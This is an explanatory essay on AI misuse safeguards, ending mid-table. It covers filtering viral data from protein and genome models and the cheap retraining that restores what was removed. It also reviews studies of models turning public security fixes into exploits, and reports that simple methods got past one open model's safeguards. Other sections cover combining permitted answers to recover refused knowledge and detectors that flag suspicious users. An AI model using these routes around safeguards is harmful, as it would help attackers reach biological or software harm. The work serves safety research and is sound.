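A protein language model learns from protein sequences much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are smaller than the leading chatbots, and developers usually release them openly, so a safeguard has to keep working even when anyone can download and modify the model.

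Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5% of the training data. They tested the models on filling in hidden parts of a protein, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

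Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins in all three tests, at least in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. The mutation test scores how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with laboratory results, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered this score by 0.124 for viral proteins. Predictions of how viral proteins fold became 2.8 percentage points less accurate, while those for other proteins improved slightly. The researchers call the filter "moderately effective", which seems fair.

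The effect grew with model size because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. The smallest models learned so little about them that there was hardly anything to withhold. Between the smallest and largest models, the unfiltered version gained 0.196 on viral mutations and a filtered version gained 0.071, about 36% as much. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

The average effect conceals large differences between viruses. In the largest filtered model, a single virus family accounted for more than three-quarters of the drop in ability to fill in hidden sequence. Most of the drop was also on human viruses outside the researchers' list of pathogens of particular concern. A good average therefore does not show that a filter works for the viruses that worry people most.

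The lost performance came back when the researchers trained the filtered models on the removed proteins. For the largest model this cost at most $79 in rented computing. The other rows below apply the same rental price and efficiency to the amounts of computing they report for the smaller models:

| Model size | Computing cost of restoring viral sequence prediction |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million parameters | Less than $0.15 |
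| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

The restored models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gap they had closed on viral proteins. When the researchers gave the largest restored model and its unfiltered counterpart the same extra training in predicting mutations, the two performed almost equally well, so the restoration had recovered more than the score on one test.

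Extra training on non-viral material, which the filter had let through, rebuilt some of the lost ability. It closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap on one set of viral mutation tests and 33% on another. The same training improved the unfiltered model by more, so the filtered model stayed behind.

Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences between neighbouring sizes are less certain than the overall trend. They also tried only one kind of attack and mention that attacks requiring fewer resources may exist.

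### Whether size makes filtering safer

Language models show the same widening gap. Rathi and Radford found that their finer filter left the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing. The filter that removed whole documents left it about as good as one trained with about 30 times less. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap kept widening as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while barely hurting performance on the subjects they kept.

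A wider gap does not necessarily take more retraining to close. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to undo plain filtering did not increase between models of about 100 million and one billion parameters, and may have fallen slightly. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The two results probably differ partly because Rathi and Radford originally trained larger models on more data, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size.

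Retraining a larger model costs more because each token takes more computing to process. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But their largest model is tiny compared with a leading chatbot, so extrapolating that far from a $79 bill is mostly guesswork.

### The Evo 2 and ESM3 exclusions

Developers of two prominent biology models have filtered the training data of real releases. One of these models is ESM3-open, the public version of a protein model. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes ESM3-open's developers as saying they removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers' own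 tests found much worse predictions for mutations in viral proteins and little change elsewhere.

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, were led by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that this made the model perform worse on human viruses, and that its attempts to generate proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random". The institute also says that more capable models will need further safety work. The rest of the release is open, and Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) published the model's parameters, code and filtered training data in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*.

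In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (October 2025), Wei, Che and colleagues tested how well Evo 2's data exclusion holds up under retraining. After about 29 hours of computing on one high-end chip, the model's average score for predicting mutations in human viruses rose from 0.034 to 0.164. The computing would cost about $116 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The researchers could also get a similar score without retraining, by reading the model's internal activity directly. They conclude that some of the knowledge was already in the model despite the filter.

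It is hard to say how much of the lost ability this retraining recovered, because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against. Wei and colleagues compared the retrained model with a protein model of another design, whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data, and found similar scores. If an unfiltered Evo 2 would have scored 0.17, retraining recovered nearly everything the filter had taken away, but if it would have scored 0.40, retraining recovered only about a third. Without that score, it is also impossible to tell from the original score of 0.034 how much the filter achieved.

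Black and colleagues also retrained Evo 2 and got a weaker result. They tested whether it could identify mutations that help a virus it hadn't been trained on escape the immune system. The retrained model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a tool built for the task scored 0.8. On other viruses left out of its training, the model's advantage over a version retrained on harmless viruses was too small to be statistically reliable.

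Righetti, Lukosiute and Black (2026) report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no biology background later repeated part of this work with an AI coding agent over a weekend for about $760, even though Black's team had withheld its data and code. They think the actual risk from a retrained Evo 2 is most likely low, because other public models already do better.

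By the same reasoning, removing the ability from Evo 2 took little away from an attacker. Leaving the material out would matter more for a model that outperformed everything else.

### How far the tests are from harm

All these experiments use proxies, and none tests whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues state that no existing benchmark translates a change in their scores into biological risk.

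The scores can mislead even as measures of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on false biology, expecting this to protect them better than only leaving out the dangerous material. Scores on the dangerous subject often rose instead, and the researchers suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess.

The proxies could exaggerate the danger or understate it. Wei and colleagues describe the retrained Evo 2's predictions as modest and not readily exploitable, so a large relative recovery may mean little in practice. But Black and colleagues point out that an attacker can tolerate far more failures than a vaccine developer can, so a model that occasionally produces something workable might be more dangerous than its poor average performance suggests. Black and colleagues tested only the retrained model's predictions, not whether it could design anything.

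Failed attacks have a similar limitation, because they show only the minimum that a better attacker could achieve. Successful attacks, like those in the protein experiments, give a firmer result, because someone with the same data and skill would need no more resources than the researchers used.

### Controlling the data or the model

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the model or to the data that would restore its abilities may also be necessary. Their experiments give some support to controlling the data. The models needed sequences from a virus family to become good at predicting it, and sequences from other families did not readily make up for missing ones. Wei and colleagues similarly found that retraining Evo 2 carried over well to close relatives of the viruses in the new data, but poorly to more distant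 ones. Withholding data on a whole branch of related viruses could therefore leave a lasting gap in a model's abilities, while withholding data on a single species would do little.

Most of the relevant protein data is already public, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding it out of their estimate. Filtering public data out of a model's training doesn't stop anyone else from getting it. Restrictions are more promising for data that does not exist yet, and Righetti and colleagues support a proposal to check the identity and purpose of anyone who wants the most worrying new datasets. This would apply tiered access to training data and make filtering less important, because most developers would never have the data.

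Filtering is somewhat more promising for language models. Dangerous practical knowledge may be scattered across many sources or exist only in experts' heads. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about how much it costs to collect, an attacker would spend far more on the material than on computing. That advantage could shrink as AI agents get better at finding and sorting documents. In the weekend experiment, the agent assembled the missing dataset from public sources.

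A company can instead control the filtered model by keeping it on its own servers. It can then refuse to retrain the model on dangerous material, and a user who gets past the model's refusals will get less of that material from it. The company could also give approved researchers a version connected to a restricted library, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, since filtered models can use information they are given even if it was left out of their training.

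The usual objection is that training a separate model for each group of users is expensive. Roland and colleagues avoided this by confining what a model learns about each sensitive subject to its own removable module. One training run then produces a general model and several specialist versions, at about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models separately. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and it resisted a small retraining attack about as well. A larger attack would probably restore some of the ability, as it does after ordinary filtering. The developer would also have to keep the removed modules secure, because anyone who stole one along with the main model could restore the ability without any retraining.

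## Experiments that measure how much can be rebuilt from what was released

In the filtering experiments, researchers removed knowledge from a model and measured what it could no longer do. In other experiments, researchers give a capable model the released part of something and measure how closely it can reconstruct the withheld part.

A complete experiment needs three runs of the same task. The model works without the released part in one run, which gives the baseline. It works with the released part in another, and with the withheld part as well in the third. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, use a ratio of this kind, which they call the performance gap recovered:

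share recovered = (score with the release − baseline) / (score with the withheld part − baseline)

Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks unaided, 50% with the released parts, and 80% with the released and withheld parts together. The released parts then provide half of the total improvement. If the model solved 78% with the released parts alone, withholding the rest would achieve almost nothing.

Many experiments leave out one of the runs. Without the baseline, nobody can tell whether the model rebuilt the withheld part from what was released or could have produced it anyway. A low score is hard to interpret without the third run, because the withheld part might have been well protected or the task might just have been hard.

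### Adding information piece by piece

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a particularly clean form of the design in *CyberGym*. They collected 1,507 real flaws, all fixed long ago, from 188 software projects. AI agents, which are models that can run programs and react to the results, had to produce an input that triggered each flaw. A computer checked that the input crashed the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

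The agents worked with four levels of information. The first was only the program's code. The second added a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, the third added a record of where the program crashes, and the fourth added the fix. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, triggered 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9% with the description. The crash record and the fix raised its success rate much further. The model did equally well on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, so memory of old bug reports probably does not explain the 3.5%.

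Researchers who want a realistic test often stop at the description. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) does so because the two higher levels "leak parts of the solution".

The scores are out of date. The best agents of 2025 scored about 20% when given the description. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai reported 84.5% for its open-weight model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Better models get more out of a fix but also need it less. If the 84.5% comes from the usual version of the test, which provides only the description, adding the fix could raise the score by at most 15.5 points.

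### Anthropic's patch study

A crash shows that someone has located the flaw and can trigger it. Turning the crash into an exploit usually takes much more work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured both steps for N-days, which are flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet fixed.

The researchers chose 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages. They gave each model the published code change, the program before and after the change, and the severity rating from Mozilla, the browser's maker. They withheld the security advisory, the original bug report and the test Mozilla's engineers wrote for the fix. The models therefore received close to what an outsider would see when Mozilla publishes a fix.

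They also chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft does not publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program before and after each fix, along with Microsoft's short public advisories. A successful exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The times below use the fastest successful attempt and assume that work on all the flaws started together:

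| | 18 Firefox fixes | 21 Windows kernel fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last crash | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Working exploits, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time to last exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Crashes, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Working exploits, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

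The 5.7-hour figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Producing the Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total at Anthropic's prices for using the model. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues say software makers had planned their release schedules assuming that such work takes experts weeks.

Weaker models got much less out of the same fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 could crash only two of the 18 Firefox builds. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one Firefox exploit each, and only Mythos Preview wrote any for Windows. Mythos Preview was also more consistent, triggering seven of the Firefox flaws in all 50 attempts at each, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

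How well a partial release protects people can depend on which model the attacker has. Keeping exploit code private would have protected against all 21 Windows flaws if the attacker had only Opus 4.8, but against only 13 if the attacker had Mythos Preview. The models differed more in producing exploits than in producing crashes, so withholding a finished exploit still hinders people with weaker tools, even when they can find the flaw.

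Human judgments of difficulty poorly predicted what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. A company that uses such ratings to decide which fixes are urgent, or how much it can safely say about them, may need to recalibrate the ratings.

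The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla had published the relevant fix 18 days before it released Firefox 148, the first version to include it. The researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, but an attacker with the same model on the day of publication could have had a working exploit about 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix. The median wait between publication and release for the 18 fixes was 19 days.

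The study has no run without the fixes, so it does not show how much they helped. Mythos Preview might have found some of these flaws from the code alone. The fixes account for at most the eight Firefox exploits in this test.

### Why makers cannot keep a fix to themselves

A fix works only once it is on the user's computer, and an attacker can be a user. Anyone with the versions from before and after the fix can compare them. A maker could send the fix to a few important customers early, but everyone else would stay exposed in the meantime, and each early recipient could leak it.

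Attackers can see Firefox fixes even sooner, because Mozilla develops the browser in public. Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* says that outsiders watch published changes for security fixes, and that Mozilla has both documented and suspected cases of this. Mozilla therefore withholds what it can about each fix. Its *Security Bug Approval Process* tells engineers to leave out tests where possible, since a test can show exactly what the problem is. Its *Fixing Security Bugs* suggests presenting the change as something else, such as a performance improvement.

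Mozilla also tries to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and releasing it to users. An engineer who signs as tom reminded Firefox developers that his team approves security fixes for publication during only about two-thirds of each four-week cycle. Fixes that are ready in the remaining third usually have to wait. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates between major versions roughly weekly instead of monthly.

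Disguising a security fix helps only if attackers fail to recognise it. Anthropic's study did not test this, because the researchers told the models which changes were security fixes.

### How far the laboratory was from a real attack

Other conditions in the study made the task easier. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript component by itself, without the browser's other defences. Anthropic had switched off its safeguards, and at the time it offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. A real attacker must also find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection.

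*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much two of these conditions matter. The researchers gave agents 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it, but withheld the fix and allowed two hours to write an exploit. With safeguards and standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers repeated the successful cases with standard defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on none, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The researchers did not try to get around the filters, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would stop a determined attacker.

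In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI removed several of the artificial conditions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked the complete Firefox browser, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Nobody told the model which of the public changes were security fixes. It built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

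KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, and that Mozilla had described the fixes as ordinary improvements. That disguise therefore failed against a model that anyone can download. Another Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple methods got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's result does not depend on Anthropic's finding.

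The model needed more than the fixes to build its attacks. According to a Russian news item, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), each attack took 12 to 48 hours and also relied on an unpublished flaw that the model found itself. Mozilla patched that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The experiment therefore combines rebuilding from the fixes with independent discovery.

The same news item reports that a similar attempt on Google's Chrome browser failed after about $100,000 of spending. Chrome may have stronger defences, or its fixes may be public for less time before they ship. One failure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a better model might succeed. More than one research group has used this approach. Google also reported an AI framework that turned fixes into exploits with no human involvement, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework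 turned security patches into exploits*.

### Answers a model is willing to give

A software maker publishes a fix once, whereas an AI company releases its model's answers one at a time. The leakage theory described earlier shows that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one, but not how often they do in practice. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, set out to measure it. They imagine someone who has a weak model that answers anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define uplift as:

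misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate with the weak model alone

Most existing safety tests were too easy to measure this. An attacker could solve most of the tasks with an internet search or a weak model without safeguards. On the relevant parts of one popular test, most models scored above 80%. When the weak model already succeeds, the formula gives an uplift near zero, even if the strong model would help a lot with a harder task.

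Many questions in tests of dangerous knowledge were close to a dangerous subject without being harmful, so they did not trigger safeguards and could not be used to test whether those safeguards worked. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions on a leading test.

Brown and colleagues therefore wanted questions that a weak model gets wrong, that a strong model with safeguards refuses, and that a strong model without safeguards can answer. The last condition excludes questions that are impossible or badly written. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates, and strong models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them. Models with safeguards refused 1,227 of those, and only 50 biology questions remained after the researchers removed the ones that weak models could answer. They also produced a set on cybersecurity, where the uplift was smaller.

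When the researchers asked GPT-5 the 50 questions directly, it answered about 1% correctly because it refused nearly all the rest. By itself, a small open-weight model did no better than guessing. With answers that GPT-5 was willing to give, the small model got about half of them right. The refusals still gave some protection, since this indirect route did worse than just asking when the questions were harmless ones that the strong model would answer directly.

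Brown and colleagues selected questions that the weak models had failed, so the uplift on a typical question would be smaller. They also assumed that an answer was right if strong models agreed on it, and choosing an answer from a list is much easier than carrying out a project. The result therefore does not mean that users could recover half of what a model's safeguards block.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) found that people can complete harmful tasks far more often by combining several models than by using any one of them, even when each model is safe by itself. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that individually acceptable outputs from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one.

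All such figures depend on the weak model used as the baseline, and that baseline keeps rising. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed models they matched on hacking tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The uplift from a safeguarded model can therefore shrink over time even if its safeguards don't improve, because attackers can do more without it.

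### Judging the user instead of the answer

A filter that examines one request at a time has little evidence of harm if each answer is acceptable on its own. Brown and colleagues tested this by having a detector rank requests by how suspicious they were. The score is the proportion of the time that the detector ranked a harmful request above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A standard detector scored 0.71 on requests that openly tried to get around a refusal, but only 0.60 on innocent-looking requests that served a harmful task. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

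The alternative is to look at what one person has asked over time. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. The larger of the two models they tried scored 0.71 on single requests and 0.86 on users. The smaller one improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

False alarms are a serious drawback of this defence. In the experiment, they became much more common when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. Even a much better detector would have this problem, because so few users are attackers. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are planning harm, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag almost 10,000 innocent people, or about 125 for each attacker it caught. To flag fewer innocent people than attackers, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one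 innocent user in 12,500.

Brown and colleagues propose that the company refuse all further requests from a flagged user. Like strict limits on answers, this would mainly burden people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Staff could review each case first, but they would then be reading the private conversations of thousands of innocent customers.

Monitoring reduces privacy even when it flags no one, because the company has to keep some of what people ask and link it to a lasting identity. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts, and suggest that companies might want stronger checks on identity or payment. Those checks would apply to everyone, including people with good reasons to ask anonymously about an illness or a legal problem. They also would not stop someone who spreads requests across several companies or uses an open-weight model at home, where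 nobody keeps a record.

Storing requests and checking identity are easier to justify for a small set of very dangerous subjects than for general use. The company could keep only the requests that a first filter flags as suspicious, delete them after a set period, and ask for proof of identity only when someone wants help with those subjects. This would come close to tiered access. Even then, nobody can calculate from these experiments how many false alarms there would be, because Brown and colleagues built their users from test questions instead of observing real customers.

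### Pointers and quick checks

Software fixes revealed more than permitted answers did, partly because they point directly to the withheld part. The typical program in CyberGym has about 387,000 lines of code, and the typical fix changes seven lines in one file. A permitted answer from an AI model may help a user without showing what else to ask.

Software also lets an attacker check each guess quickly, because an agent can run its input, see whether the program crashes and try again. The small model in Brown and colleagues' experiment had no such test to identify its wrong conclusions. Exploits are harder to write where feedback is poor. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of flaws in ordinary programs but only 6% of those in the Linux kernel. The researchers give several reasons for the gap, including the lack of information after a crash.

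As noted earlier, a vague hint can be enough when guesses are quick to test. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) gives one anecdote that fits this point, quoting a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before its public fix "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

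## Trials with people and expert forecasts: does missing information hold people back

Testing a guess in biology requires obtaining materials, finding a laboratory and doing the work by hand. If those requirements stop people first, withholding or releasing text makes little difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) therefore recommends studying the whole process, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, instead of only testing what a model knows.

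The effect of withholding a method depends on how missing information and lack of skill combine. Suppose success requires both the right method and enough skill, and withholding the method cuts the share of people who have it from 80% to 20%. The share who succeed then falls from 4% to 1% if 5% of people have the skill, and from 40% to 10% if half do. Withholding prevents three-quarters of the successes in both cases, so scarce skill does not by itself make it pointless. But the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that having the skill and having the method are independent. If the few people with the skill can also find the method themselves, withholding it stops almost nobody.

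### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to document or teach because it comes from experience or muscle memory. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on it, because designers acquire judgement through practice and from experienced colleagues. If a generation stopped doing the work, their successors could not learn it from documents alone and would have to reinvent part of it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She argued that even well-funded programmes with access to the scientific literature struggled because skills transferred poorly between teams, and secrecy and bad management made this worse.

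If they are right, publishing a method gives an outsider less than it appears to. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the barrier looks higher than it is because people use one term for skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and offer these estimates:

| Skill | Time a newcomer needs |
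|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. But those graduates had teachers, and the worry about novices concerns people learning alone. The two sides may also have different projects in mind. A state programme to make reliable weapons in quantity probably needs more of the skills at the bottom of the table than someone making a single crude attempt. The main question is which skills an attack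 requires, and experts have good reason not to discuss that in detail in public.

### The Active Site trial

The best public evidence about novices comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' filters for dangerous requests were off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

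The five tasks included growing cells and assembling DNA. Three of them formed a core series that resembled the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, but no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

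Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about equally consistent with AI help cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with it more than doubling the rate.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

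The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis devised after the main one, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

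Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures but did bring a modest benefit. That seems right for those models, but it may not hold for later ones. The trial gives some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Yet over 93% of each group failed the core sequence, even in a laboratory equipped for them. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the separate tasks into one project.

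### When the advice is wrong

Poor manual skill may not explain all those failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this for the DNA task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way of joining them, which a person can do at a computer.

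Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 produced the right result. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which implied a 21% success rate at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage to 41%.

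The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who arrived at a workable plan may have been more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the other 31 would have failed anyway. Still, more than half of those who started were working from wrong information, some of which came from the AI models.

This part of the trial was also a small test of rebuilding. Participants had everything they needed to derive the correct plan, but most did not manage it with the models of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Novices may therefore now be able to rebuild a method that similar novices could not have rebuilt in 2025. Many would still fail to carry it out, as did 17 of the 29 participants who had a workable plan.

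The participants' opinions point to both problems. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some of what they lacked is easier to show than to describe. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Trials on screen and on paper

AI makes a much bigger difference on tasks that involve no hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than novices using AI, so the novices were not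 getting the most out of the models.

The two trials' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because answering a question correctly is only one part of a laboratory project. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, but that was not enough for them to complete the laboratory work.

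AI developers' own trials have mostly tested planning. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting a trial of this kind. Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

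For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios using the model. All of their plans had critical shortcomings, but specialists who worked with the model consistently produced largely feasible ones. In another trial, participants had to write a laboratory procedure for a difficult virus already in the literature. They averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a set of published notes on the assessment.

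Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline is reasonable for measuring how much AI has added in total, but it overstates what a new model adds for someone who already has last year's model.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired someone skilled in using AI with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialist teams, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the AI model, but every team had it, so the exercise does not show how much the model contributed.

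Anthropic also noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, some of which were off by a factor of ten or more. Together with the Active Site result, this suggests that trained biologists may make up more of Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" than novices do. Trained biologists already have much of the skill and can recognise bad advice, so missing information may be what stops them. The evidence is thin, because Anthropic was testing its own models and its trained participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work.

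### Coaching and automation

Jia and colleagues separate the physical skill in tacit knowledge from the expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Physical skill takes practice even with good coaching, but an AI could supply some of the judgement, for instance by looking at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. In the Active Site trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images, although those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

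Robots might make hands-on practice unnecessary. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which the model proposed experiments, ran them and learned from the results. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, goes further and describes automated laboratories as "removing the need for years of hands-on training". OpenAI's result is weak support for that claim, because two companies with specialist staff built the laboratory, no novice was given the system to use, and the result was a lower cost.

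A company that runs automated experiments for customers lowers the skill barrier, but it can also check who the customers are and refuse the work. Cheap robots that people own themselves would lower the barrier without adding that check.

### What experts expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which conducted the study, gives these median answers from the experts:

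| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
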